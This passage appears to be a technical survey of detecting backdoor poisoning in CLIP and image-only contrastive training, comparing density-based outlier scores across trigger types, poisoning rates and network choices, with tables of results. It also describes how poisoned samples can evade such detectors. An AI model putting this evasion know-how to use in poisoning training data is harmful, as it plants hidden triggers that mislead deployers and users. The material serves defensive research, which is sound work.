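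Whether DAO beats SLOF can depend on the dimension estimator. On the synthetic data, Anderberg and colleagues also tried TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours. With the second cluster at 32 dimensions, DAO with TwoNN reached 98.0%, ahead of SLOF's 95.5%, but at 2 dimensions it reached 95.4%, behind SLOF's 99.2%. They also tried two versions of LIDL, which estimates dimension from how the density of the data changes when noise is added. With these, DAO reached about 94% and 91% at 32 dimensions, both below SLOF, which doesn't correct for dimension.

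Anderberg and colleagues suspect that the weaker LIDL version, which uses a neural network, learned mainly from the inliers and so gave poor estimates near outliers. They also advise caution with estimators that smooth over a neighbourhood, although the one they tested did as well as maximum likelihood. Smoothing may do little harm to DAO when a poisoned sample is alone, because all the exponents in the sample's score come from clean neighbours. If its neighbours are poisoned too, the exponents are their LIDs, which the attacker can partly control.

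## A direct comparison on image-caption training data

Huang and colleagues tested k-distance, SLOF, DAO, LID and isolation forest on the same poisoned datasets. They found that when CLIP trains on poisoned data, the poisoned images usually have much sparser neighbourhoods than the clean ones. Scores that respond to this sparsity can find the poisoned images without labels or clean data. This worked very well on one type of image network and less reliably on another.

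### Ten attack settings and two image networks

The main experiments used 2.3 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a public dataset collected from the web. For each attack, Huang and colleagues poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the pairs, trained a CLIP model on the poisoned dataset, and took deep features from its image network. That network was either ResNet-50, a convolutional network that applies small filters across the whole picture, or ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how they relate. Further tests used two larger public datasets, CC12M and RedCaps. RedCaps comes from Reddit, so its captions differ in style from those in CC3M.

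Huang and colleagues' ten attack settings used very different triggers, including a small patch, a pattern blended faintly into the whole image, faint stripes, slight warping and a photo filter. Some settings combined several triggers, one left the captions unchanged, and one paired a single image with many captions.

The neighbour-based scores used k = 16 and the formulas from earlier sections, and the isolation forest had 100 trees. The reference sets were random batches of 2,048 images, twice the size used in the earlier calculations. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch. At 0.1%, it shares the batch with two others on average. The chance of sharing it with 16 or more at that rate is less than one in a billion, so poisoned images almost never fill all 16 neighbour positions. Batching therefore prevents the complete masking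 that affected the small examples with k = 2.

Using one value of k also makes these results more realistic than those of Anderberg and colleagues, who chose k by AUC.

### Near-perfect results on ResNet-50

The table shows the AUC in four of the tests. In the clean-label test, all five scores fell within the range shown.

| Image network and attack | SLOF | DAO | LID | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
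| ResNet-50, patch | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.29% | Isolation forest 99.73% |
| ResNet-50, blended pattern | Over 99% | Over 99% | 54.94% | k-distance and isolation forest over 99% |
| ViT-B/16, blended pattern | 88.43% | 84.50% | 12.92% | k-distance 99.68% |
| ViT-B/16, clean-label | 55–71% | 55–71% | 55–71% | k-distance and isolation forest 55–71% |

Against the patch on ResNet-50, the detectors have similar AUCs, but in a dataset this large even small differences correspond to many images. An AUC of 99.86% means that, on average, 0.14% of clean images, or about 3,200, rank above a poisoned image. The number is about 6,200 for isolation forest and 16,000 for LID. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about 230 images are poisoned. Some of the high-ranking clean images may belong to a backdoor that CC3M contains by accident.

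With so few poisoned images, the AUC is uncertain. The standard error for an AUC of 99.86% could be as large as 0.25 percentage points, more than the gap between SLOF and isolation forest. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because both scores ranked the same images, but retraining the network would add another source of variation. The patch result is therefore only weak evidence about which score is best, though it is strong evidence that they can all work.

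At this poisoning rate, most of the trees in an isolation forest contain no poisoned samples, and the forest's cuts would miss a signal spread thinly over many coordinates. Its high AUC therefore suggests that training pushed the patched images towards extreme or unusual values on individual coordinates. The blended pattern gave a similar result on ResNet-50.

### Why LID failed on the blended pattern

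LID dropped from 99.29% on the patch to 54.94% on the blended pattern, close to chance, while the other four scores stayed above 99%. The poisoned images must still have been far from their neighbours, or k-distance would have failed too. But LID depends on how the neighbour distances compare with one another, and two things can keep it low even when the neighbours are far away.

If the distances to the 16 nearest neighbours vary a lot, the estimated LID is low no matter how far away the nearest one is. This happened in the earlier example, where the poisoned sample was at 52, beyond a loose clean group.

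The other is the presence of other poisoned images nearby. Suppose a poisoned image has 16 clean neighbours at nearly the same distance, so that the logarithms in the LID formula average −0.025. Its estimated LID is 1/0.025, or 40. If another poisoned image at half the k-distance replaces one of these neighbours, the estimate falls to about 15, and with two such replacements it falls to about 9. Half is realistic, given the similarities that Carlini and Terzis measured. The k-distance hardly changes, because it depends only on the farthest of the 16.

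At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 87% of poisoned images share their batch with at least one other poisoned image. At 0.01%, only 19% do, which is too few to bring the AUC down to 55% if LID ranks the rest well. The second explanation therefore works only at the higher rates in the study, while the first could apply at any rate.

On ViT-B/16, LID did far worse than chance against the blended pattern, with an AUC of 12.92%. A defender who removed the images with the highest LID would have discarded clean data and kept nearly all the poison. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 87%, but reversing it for the patch on ResNet-50 would give less than 1%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to remove the images with the highest LID or the lowest.

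### When plain k-distance beats the density ratios

With the blended pattern, detectors that had scored almost equally on ResNet-50 also differed on ViT-B/16. Plain k-distance reached 99.68%, SLOF 88.43% and DAO 84.50%. On average, k-distance ranked about 7,000 clean images as more suspicious than a poisoned one, compared with 266,000 for SLOF and 357,000 for DAO.

Poison that lies near sparse clean data would produce this pattern, because sparse neighbours lower its SLOF but not its k-distance. Poisoned neighbours would have a similar effect, but two out of 16 would reduce the average ratio only slightly, so sparse clean neighbours are the more likely cause.

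These results give a defender little reason to prefer DAO to SLOF. Against the patch on ResNet-50, both had the same AUC, only 0.14 points below the maximum. Against the blended pattern on ViT-B/16, where there was room for improvement, DAO scored 3.9 points lower than SLOF. That gap is about as large as DAO's average lead over SLOF on the ordinary datasets that Anderberg and colleagues tested.

Random error in DAO's exponents may be part of the reason, since they are estimated from only 16 neighbours. DAO is designed to measure density ratios correctly, but even an accurate correction can make the score less useful if distance alone separates the poison from the clean samples.

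Plain k-distance is not safe for every dataset either, because uneven density in the clean data can mislead it. Contrastive training may reduce this problem by spreading clean images fairly evenly through the feature space, which would leave less for SLOF to correct. The high AUC of k-distance in these tests is consistent with this explanation.

### The weak clean-label result

Every score detected the clean-label attack on ViT-B/16 poorly. The AUCs ranged from 54.73% to 71.48%, so a defender would have to discard a large part of the dataset to remove most of the poison.

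The attack worked only 19% of the time on this network, compared with 95% on ResNet-50. The low success rate probably explains much of the difficulty. If training links the trigger only weakly to the target, it is less likely to move the poisoned images away from clean images of the same subject. The captions are also correct, so nothing else moves the images towards an unrelated part of the feature space.

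An undetected weak attack is less serious than an undetected strong one, but a 19% success rate still matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. The poison also stays in the dataset, so a different network later trained on the same data may learn the backdoor much more thoroughly. A defender can reduce this risk by scoring the data with features from the type of network they plan to deploy, or from several types.

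Outlier scores worked better on the convolutional network than on the transformer, but this gap could reflect the network, the amount of poison, or both. The patch attack used a poisoning rate of 0.01% on ResNet-50 and 0.1% on ViT-B/16. The higher rate raises the average number of other poisoned images in a poisoned image's batch from 0.2 to 2.

Using the same poisoning rate for both networks would not fully solve this problem. If an attack works on one network and fails on the other, their features differ because only one network has learned the backdoor. A fairer test would adjust each network's poisoning rate until the attack success rates matched, then use reference sets with the same expected number of poisoned images.

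### Why methods for labelled data struggle

Huang and colleagues also tested Anti-backdoor learning and Cognitive Distillation, two defences that came from work on classifiers, and SafeCLIP, which was designed for CLIP. They conclude that existing methods fail on CLIP where simple density scores succeed, and the way each defence works helps explain why.

Anti-backdoor learning flags samples whose training loss falls unusually fast. In a classifier, every poisoned sample has the same target label, which the trigger alone is enough to predict. The network often learns this shortcut before it learns to recognise the real objects, so the poisoned samples reach a low loss early.

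CLIP has no fixed label to predict. For each image, training compares the correct caption with all the other captions in the batch, using a loss of the form

loss(i) = −ln [ exp(τ·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a scale that the model learns. The loss depends on which other captions happen to be present. Suppose τ is 100, the correct caption has a similarity of 0.30, and the only serious competitor has a similarity of 0.25. The loss is about 0.007. If another batch contains a caption that fits equally well, the loss for the same image and caption rises to 0.69. A low loss can therefore mean that the other captions in the batch were easy to rule out.

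The amount of poison matters too. Classifier experiments often poison a large share of one class, so the trigger appears many times in each pass through the data. With 230 poisoned pairs among 2.3 million, it appears once in every 10,000 pairs, so the network has few early opportunities to learn the shortcut, even if the shortcut is easy to learn.

Cognitive Distillation searches each image for the smallest part that produces the same network output as the whole image. For a backdoored classifier, the trigger alone may be enough to preserve the class scores, so a very small part is suspicious. CLIP's image network instead outputs a vector with hundreds of coordinates. Even if a trigger patch determines which caption is closest, the rest of the picture can still affect the vector, so preserving all of it may require keeping much more of the image.

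*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCLIP as dividing the training pairs into a probably clean group and a risky group, based on how well each image matches its caption. SafeCLIP trains the model to match images with captions only on the first group, which it gradually expands. But clean-label poison has correct captions, and many harmless web captions describe their pictures badly. The matches are also scored by the model under attack. Early in training it can't score any caption reliably, and if it later learns the backdoor, it will score a caption about bananas as a good match for a patched photograph of a dog.

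Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, also argue that label-based defences don't carry over to contrastive training. They call standard anomaly detection ineffective because poisoned samples blend seamlessly into the clean features. This claim is too broad, since the article is a review with no detection experiments of its own and the ResNet-50 results contradict the claim. It fits the clean-label attack on ViT-B/16 better.

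### Running time

Huang and colleagues scored CC3M in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. This is one GPU-hour, about 1% of the GPU time needed to train each model. The full defence trains a model twice, so it would take roughly 200 GPU-hours at this scale.

Most of the scoring time probably goes to running images through the network. ResNet-50 needs several billion arithmetic operations for one image. Comparing that image's feature vector with the 2,047 others in its batch takes only about 4 million if each vector has 1,024 coordinates. Running time is therefore not a good reason to choose one neighbour-based score over another.

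Because the batch size is fixed, the total time grows in proportion to the number of images. At the same speed, scoring 400 million images on four GPUs would take a little under two days. Cognitive Distillation scales less well in practice because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every image, which takes many passes through the network. Anti-backdoor learning adds little computation, since training already computes the losses it needs.

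### An independent test with very different results

The researchers who ran the five-way comparison also helped develop some of the methods they tested. Hanxun Huang led the earlier work on Cognitive Distillation, Yige Li and Xingjun Ma helped develop anti-backdoor learning, and James Bailey helped design DAO. They knew how to run these methods, and they reported poor results for two of their own. They also reported that k-distance and SLOF, which they didn't invent, did as well as DAO or better. But no other team appears to have repeated the comparison under the same conditions.

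*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to an independent check, got a very different result when it ran Huang and colleagues' detector as a baseline against 19 attacks. On a patch attack, the detector removed 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, no better than random removal. Across all the attacks, it removed an average of 7.4% of the poisoned pairs.

Ordinary variation between experiments can't explain this gap, so the two teams must have tested substantially different conditions. The AUC that Huang and colleagues reported for SLOF and DAO means that, on average, 0.14% of clean images outrank a poisoned image. At most 2.8% of poisoned images can then have more than 5% of the clean images above them, so a defender who accepted a 5% false-positive rate would catch at least 97% of the poisoned images.

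The most likely difference is the network that supplied the features. In Li and colleagues' setting, the defender filters the data before training and can use only public pretrained networks. They don't say which network they used for Huang and colleagues' detector. If it was a public one, it had never trained on the trigger, so its training would not have separated the features of poisoned images from those of clean ones.

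Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They measured the density around images in a public CLIP model, using five attacks that succeeded against models trained on the poisoned data. For four of the attacks, clean and poisoned images had almost the same density, and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images caught between 3% and 7% of the poisoned ones. The same threshold caught 75% of the poisoned images from the fifth attack, which deliberately picks them from one visual neighbourhood.

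The size of the dataset may also matter. The patch attack used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, less than a twentieth of the number in the original study, and the backdoor seems to have been unstable at this scale. Attack success was 62.5 percentage points lower after Huang and colleagues' detector removed 4.8% of the poison, but only 37.5 points lower after TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' own method, removed all of it. Each difference was measured against a separate undefended model, and the gaps between the reported figures suggest that only eight test images were used. A network trained on this data might not have learned the trigger well enough to make the poison stand out.

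The average of 7.4% needs similar care. In three of the 19 tests, the detector removed almost no samples, clean or poisoned, so those results provide little evidence of how well it ranked them. Nine of the other attacks targeted models that generate text from images, which Huang and colleagues did not study. But the detector still did poorly on most of the attacks against image-caption training, which is a reason to check that it works before applying it to new data or a different network.

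A much simpler filter used a public CLIP model to measure how well each image matched its caption, and removed the worst matches. On the same patch attack, it removed 97.4% of the poison and 4.55% of the clean pairs. The public model had not learned the attacker's association, so it gave the wrong captions low match scores. Caption matching therefore works best with a network that has not trained on the poison, whereas density scores appear to need one that has. A defender can use both, but caption matching caught none of the poison in two attacks with plausible captions and only 1% in another.

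Li and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection to density scores. An attack succeeds through the combined effect of many poisoned samples, while a density score measures how unusual each sample looks. They argue that an attacker can therefore make every sample look normal without weakening the attack. Their argument is convincing for features from a public network, which the attack hasn't changed, but less convincing for features from a network trained on the poison, because the combined effect of the poisoned samples moves them in the feature space. To avoid detection there, an attacker has to control how the network represents the poisoned samples after training.

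TraceGuard looks for relationships between samples instead, such as an uncommon phrase that recurs across captions of dissimilar images. It removed 98.4% of the poison on average and 5.4% of the clean data. However, when Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one attack, TraceGuard caught no poison at any of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, despite removing 10% of the data each time. Huang and colleagues' experiments all used rates of 0.1% or less, so TraceGuard has not been shown to be able to replace density scores when poison is that rare.

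## How the poisoning rate changes or reverses a score

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 0.1% or below. They separately repeated the patch attack on ResNet-50 at rates of up to 10%. LID's AUC fell from 99.29% at a rate of 0.01% to 69.82% at 0.1% and 0.29% at 1%. A poisoned image had a higher LID than almost every clean image at 0.01%, but a lower LID than almost all of them at 1%.

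If 1% of the 2.3 million images were poisoned, removing the 10% with the highest LID would discard about 230,000 clean images and hardly any poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate of the remaining data would rise to 1.1%.

SLOF was much more stable. With k = 16, its AUC stayed close to 100% at poisoning rates up to 5%, then dropped to 63.00% at 10%. Increasing k to 256 raised the AUC at that rate to 99.99%.

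The poisoning rate affects a score partly by determining how many poisoned images share a batch. In a random batch of 2,048 images, a poisoned image appears with an average of 0.2 other poisoned images at a rate of 0.01%, 2 at 0.1%, 20 at 1%, 102 at 5% and 205 at 10%.

### What one close companion does to LID

A poisoned neighbour much closer than the rest can lower a poisoned image's LID, which may have happened with the blended pattern. Suppose a poisoned image has 16 clean neighbours and the logarithms in the LID formula average −0.05, giving an estimate of 20. If a poisoned neighbour at a twentieth of the k-distance replaces one of the clean ones, the sum of the logarithms goes from −0.8 to about −3.75, and the estimate falls to 4.3.

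SLOF changes much less in the same situation. If the poisoned image's k-distance is twice that of each clean neighbour and equal to that of each poisoned companion, its SLOF is 2 with no companions, and each companion lowers it by only 1/16.

| Poisoned companions among the 16 neighbours | LID, companions at half the k-distance | LID, companions at a twentieth of the k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
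| 0 | 20 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 11 | 4.3 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.50 |

These distances are invented, but they show why LID can fail at a poisoning rate where SLOF still works. Even with eight companions, the poisoned image has a SLOF well above 1, while one or two can lower its LID into the clean range.

The measured AUC of 69.82% at a rate of 0.1% suggests a moderate effect. At that rate, about 13% of poisoned images have no poisoned companion in their batch. If LID ranks those as well as it did at 0.01%, the other 87% must have an average AUC of about 65%. Their LID has fallen, but on average it is still slightly higher than that of clean images. This pattern fits companions at half the k-distance better than companions at a twentieth of the k-distance.

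The calculation no longer applies once all 16 neighbours are companions. The k-distance then lies inside the poisoned group, and LID measures how that group is spread out. An AUC of 0.29% at a poisoning rate of 1% shows that the distances from the poisoned images to their neighbours varied a lot, either because a few companions were much closer than the rest or because the group extended in only a few directions. It doesn't show that the images were tightly packed, because shrinking the whole group by a factor of 100 would not change its LID.

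### Masking arrives later than a simple count predicts

If all the poisoned images formed one tight, evenly spaced group, SLOF should fail once a typical poisoned image shares its batch with at least k others. With k = 16 and batches of 2,048, about 87% of poisoned images have that many at a poisoning rate of 1%. But SLOF still worked at 5%, where a poisoned image shares its batch with about 6k others. Counting poisoned images this way correctly predicts that SLOF fails as the poisoning rate rises, but underestimates the rate at which it fails by a factor of at least five.

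At a poisoning rate of 10%, a poisoned image has 205 poisoned companions on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so its 256 nearest neighbours almost always include some clean images. SLOF should therefore recover at the larger k of 256, and it did.

LID's AUC of 0.29% doesn't fit the explanation that masking is delayed because the poison splits into several separate groups, each with fewer than 16 members in a batch. With a dozen equal groups and a poisoning rate of 1%, about 18% of poisoned images would have no member of their own group in the batch. LID should still rank those images high, which would keep its AUC far above 0.29%.

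Uneven spacing among the poisoned images would explain both scores better. Suppose the images form a cloud that thins out steadily from its centre. Most of them would then have neighbours closer to the centre, with smaller k-distances, and so would score above 1 even if every neighbour was poisoned. Clean images in a region of high dimension can score very close to 1, so a poisoned image could rank above them with a score only slightly higher than 1. With more poison, the 16 nearest neighbours cover a smaller part of the cloud, the spacing varies less across that part, and SLOF approaches 1. The cloud's shape is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the drop between 5% and 10% was so abrupt.

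Each rate requires a newly trained CLIP model, so raising the rate changes the features as well as the number of companions. A defender could try to separate the two effects by using the model trained at 1% to score its images in batches of about 200. Each poisoned image would then have two companions on average, as it did at 0.1% with the larger batches. If LID still ranked the poison last, the change in features would be the more important cause. This test would not fully separate the two effects, because smaller batches also move the clean neighbours farther away.

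Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples* reproduces the instructions for Huang and colleagues' program, which recommend the largest possible batch. The instructions also assume that the poisoning rate is low and that a random batch reflects it, and suggest using a small clean reference set where this doesn't hold. The two recommendations conflict at higher poisoning rates, because a batch ten times as large contains ten times as many poisoned companions for each poisoned sample.

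An accidental backdoor in CC3M shows how much the reference set can matter. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, making up about 0.03% of the dataset. From these pictures they recovered a trigger that should work on 98.8% of test images in a public CLIP model trained on CC12M. When one of the cake pictures appears in a batch of 2,048, the batch contains 0.7 others on average, and none about half the time, while the full dataset contains 797 others. The same picture could therefore look isolated in the batch and crowded in the full dataset, even with the same network and features.

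### Dense poison in image-only contrastive learning

The work on CLIP treats poisoned samples as unusually sparse, but research on contrastive learning from images alone has found the opposite. This kind of training takes two altered versions of each picture, for instance with different crops and colours, and teaches the model to represent them similarly. Three widely used methods are SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL.

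Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, studied attacks on SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. With no labels or captions to change, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of the target class. The main trigger strengthens one frequency in the image. This adds a faint pattern across the whole picture, so the trigger survives cropping. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 98.3% for SimCLR, 89.1% for MoCo and 61.5% for BYOL.

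They then measured the average distance between pairs of images in the features of a poisoned SimCLR model. On a normalised scale, the average was 0.0 for images with the trigger and at least 0.56 for every clean class. The zero marks the smallest average and does not mean that the images had identical features. The trigger had clearly drawn the images together, but average distance describes the width of a group, while k-distance describes the spacing within it. A wide class with thousands of images can still have closely spaced members.

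To use this as a defence, they applied DBSCAN, which groups samples into a cluster where enough of them lie within a set distance of one another. They then removed the densest clusters and retrained the model. The table shows results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The number of poisoned images left is calculated from the share removed.

| Poisoning rate | Samples needed to form a cluster | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
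|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% |

The filter detected poison more easily at higher poisoning rates. With the stricter setting of 100 samples, it caught 80.1% of the poison at a rate of 1% and 97.8% at 5%. For SLOF with a fixed k, a higher rate makes detection harder.

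A higher detection rate didn't always mean a safer model, because missing a small share of a large amount of poison can still leave many poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, missing 2.2% of the poison left about 55 images, and the attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time. The 13.3% success rate in the first row is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, so the backdoor was nearly gone, but that setting also removed a tenth of the clean data.

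At a poisoning rate of 1%, OPTICS, a clustering method related to DBSCAN but less dependent on its settings, removed 99.6% of the poisoned images and no clean ones. It took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN, on a dataset 46 times smaller than the one Huang and colleagues scored.

### DIFT: flagging the smallest k-distances

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT* (2026), turned the same observation into a score for each image. They compute k-distances, as Huang and colleagues do, but treat the smallest ones as suspicious. Their method runs while the network is training:

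1. After each pass through the data, it computes the k-distance of every training image, using an approximate neighbour search, and selects the images with the smallest values as candidates.
2. It compares each candidate with ten clean images per class, called anchors. It averages the candidate's distance to the anchors of each class and takes the lowest of these averages. Clean candidates should be close to the anchors of their own class, so the method keeps only the candidates that are far from every class.
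3. It intersects the result with those of earlier passes until the set stops changing.
4. It spreads the "poisoned" label from this set to other images with similar features, because the earlier steps miss poisoned images at the edge of the group.
5. It fine-tunes the network to push the detected images apart, and then continues training on the rest of the data.

The second step is necessary because clean images can also lie close together. DIFT searches for images that are close together but far from the rest, a combination that a density score alone can't detect.

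This seems to conflict with another finding of Li, Pang and colleagues, that many of the nearest neighbours of clean images from the target class are poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the target class itself. Poisoned images that are mixed in with a class should not be far from that class's anchors. Both findings can hold if the poisoned images lie at the edge of the class. The clean images with the smallest k-distances are probably near the centre of a class, where the average distance to the anchors is lowest, so the poisoned images only have to be farther out than those clean images.

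The table gives results for SimCLR against the frequency trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%. The pruning in the fourth column removes the parts of the network that respond most strongly to small changes in the input.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DBSCAN and retraining | Attack success, DBSCAN, retraining and pruning | Attack success, DIFT | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DIFT |
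|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

After DIFT, attack success rates with MoCo and BYOL were between 0% and 5.2%. Accuracy fell slightly on the first two datasets and by 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

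The comparison probably makes DIFT look better than it is. Its two competitors reached 47.4% and 13.1% on CIFAR-10, close to the 43.8% and 12.6% that Li, Pang and colleagues reported for a filter they had deliberately set badly. With the better setting, they reached 13.3% without pruning, and OPTICS removed nearly all the poison.

These success rates also measure the whole procedure, not just detection. When Zhu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning step on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time. By the time DIFT finds the poison, the network has already learned the trigger, and further training on cleaner data does little to remove it. A defender who retrains from scratch would avoid this problem.

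DIFT also needs supervision, in the form of ten verified anchor images per class. That comes to 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, or 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set. A web-scale collection of captioned images has no list of classes to draw anchors from.

### Why poison is sparse in one setting and dense in another

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of poisoned samples relative to k. A score that flags samples in sparse regions needs k to be larger than the number of poisoned samples that lie together in the reference set, while a score that flags samples in dense regions needs k to be smaller. In CLIP at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, nearly all of a poisoned image's 16 neighbours are clean. DIFT uses the whole training set, so at a rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 each poisoned image has 499 other poisoned images in the reference set. If an attacker altered only five of the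 50,000 images, few of the samples with the smallest k-distances would be poisoned unless k was below five.

A defender could make CLIP's poison look dense in the same way. With all 2.3 million images as the reference set, even a poisoning rate of 0.01% would give each poisoned image about 230 others like it, far more than the 16 needed to fill its neighbour positions. Its k-distance might still not be smaller than that of clean images, because clean images might also be close to their own neighbours in so large a set. How close they would be can't be determined from Huang and colleagues' batches.

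The number of poisoned images doesn't explain everything, because SLOF still detected the poison in CLIP at a rate of 5%, when each poisoned image had 102 others in its batch. SLOF also compares a sample's k-distance with those of its neighbours, while DIFT ranks k-distances across the whole dataset. An image at the sparse edge of a very dense group can therefore have a SLOF above 1 and one of the smallest k-distances in the dataset.

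The training objective probably matters as well. In the usual attack on CLIP, the false caption pulls the patched image away from pictures with similar content. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, who developed CleanCLIP, measured a distance of 1.62 between images with the trigger and their clean versions in a poisoned CLIP model. Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP, which weakens the link between trigger and caption, reduced the distance to 0.57, while ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on clean pairs left it almost unchanged at 1.58. A patched image this far from pictures of the same subject may have few clean images around it.

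Without captions, an attack can't work if the poison moves too far from the target class. Only the content of the poisoned pictures links the trigger to that class, so the network has to keep responding to both. Li, Pang and colleagues tested this by making the trigger stronger. The attack on SimCLR succeeded 57.0% of the time with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, but 0.1% of the time with one of 10 by 10 pixels, because the larger patch drowned out the rest of the picture. The attack on MoCo peaked at 64.3% with a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and also collapsed at larger sizes. A stronger trigger never harmed the attack in this way in a classifier trained on labels, since the label supplies the link. A false caption should supply it in CLIP, which would let an attacker use a conspicuous trigger even if the poisoned images end up far from all the clean ones.

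Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that the poisoned group becomes tighter as the poisoning rate γ rises. The proof gives an upper limit on the distance between the features of two samples, and the rate enters that limit through the factor

1 − γ²(1 − 1/C)

where C is larger for triggers that make different images more alike. Even if C is infinite, raising the rate from 0.01% to 10% reduces this factor by only 1%. The theorem is therefore no explanation for a score that reverses between 0.01% and 1%, and the measured distances are much better evidence that the poison clusters.

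At a poisoning rate of 1%, CLIP's patched images had a lower LID than clean ones, but images poisoned with BadNets had a higher LID in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues, which used classifiers trained on labels. The neighbours of the BadNets images came from the same class, a tenth of which was poisoned, so there was no shortage of other poisoned images. If COLLIDER stops the network from learning the trigger, the poisoned images would remain scattered because they show many different objects under one wrong label.

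Poison can also be dense because of how the attacker makes it, regardless of what the network learns. *Beta Poisoning* lowers a model's accuracy without planting a backdoor. It builds each poisoned sample as a weighted sum of real samples from one class, adjusts the weights to put the result where that class is most common, and gives it the label of another class. Averages vary less than individual samples (an equal mixture of 16 unrelated samples has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single sample), so the poisoned samples gather near the middle of the class they imitate.

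Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, flag samples with a low average distance to their nearest neighbours, using 10% of the dataset as the number of neighbours. With a suitable threshold, this found every poisoned sample on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. They designed the score after looking at where Beta Poisoning puts its samples, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score works against attacks that put them elsewhere.

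### Would a two-sided score help?

A two-sided score would flag both unusually high and unusually low values, so a defender would not need to know whether the poison is sparse or dense. But with SLOF, a two-sided score would do little to find a large poisoned group. SLOF is close to 1 inside any evenly spaced group, however dense, so those samples would rank as the most normal in the dataset.

LID looks like a better candidate, because the poison went from one end of its ranking to the other. We can roughly estimate what a defender would gain by assuming that the LIDs of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the AUCs that Huang and colleagues measured. The defender accepts losing 5% of the clean images, and removes either the 5% with the highest LID or 2.5% from each end.

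| Poisoning rate | AUC of LID | Poison caught, highest 5% only | Poison caught, 2.5% from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.29% | 97% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 69.82% | 18% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.29% | 0% | 97% |

Checking both ends of the LID ranking lowers the score only slightly when the poisoned images are at the top, and greatly improves it when they are at the bottom. It fails at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where the poisoned images are shifting from the top to the bottom and overlap with the clean ones. The true result at that rate could be better than 11% if images without poisoned companions still have a very high LID and those with several already have a very low one. The AUC alone can't distinguish these two groups from a single group in the middle.

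Plain k-distance may have a smaller detection gap at intermediate poisoning rates. A poisoned image's k-distance hardly changes as other poisoned images fill its first 15 neighbour positions, then drops abruptly when they fill the sixteenth. At a rate where only some poisoned images have enough poisoned neighbours, the poison would split between the two ends of the ranking, and a two-sided score could catch both parts. For this to happen, poisoned images must be farther from clean images than clean images are from each other, and closer to one another than clean images are.

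The lower end would also contain harmless duplicates and placeholders, which are the standard images a download often returns under the original caption when an address has expired. A defender might accept these false alarms, because removing such images does a model little harm. Removing a common but varied subject would do more harm, and DIFT relies on its clean anchors to avoid that.

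## Choosing features, neighbours and a cut-off without labels

Before computing an outlier score, researchers and defenders have to choose a network, a layer, a reference set, a value of k and a cut-off. Researchers can try several options and keep the one with the highest AUC because they planted the poison themselves. A defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't use AUC to compare the options.

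### Has the network learned the trigger?

Huang and colleagues took their features from CLIP models trained on the poisoned data. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how training on poisoned data affects a different score. They add random noise to an image and record how much a classifier's output probabilities change. A trigger holds the output steady, so the probabilities change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison, the AUC was 89.2% after 20 epochs of training, 92.5% after 50 and 99.6% after 100, while the attack success rate was 83%, 94% and 99%. Their score isn't an outlier score, but both kinds of score depend on how strongly the network responds to the trigger, so a defender who stops training early to save time will probably get weaker features.

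Companies often leave a pretrained encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on top. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that poisoned and clean samples are hard to tell apart in this setting, even with 20% of the target class poisoned. The features just before the output are only a linear transformation of what the fixed encoder produces, so training on the poisoned data can do little to separate the two groups.

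*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) reports the opposite result. It describes each image by statistics from the normalisation layers of a pretrained network, and these separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the network was trained robustly. But attackers in this setting can use the same network to design their perturbations, so the network already responds to those perturbations. A checkerboard patch that an attacker chose without using the network might not stand out in the same way.

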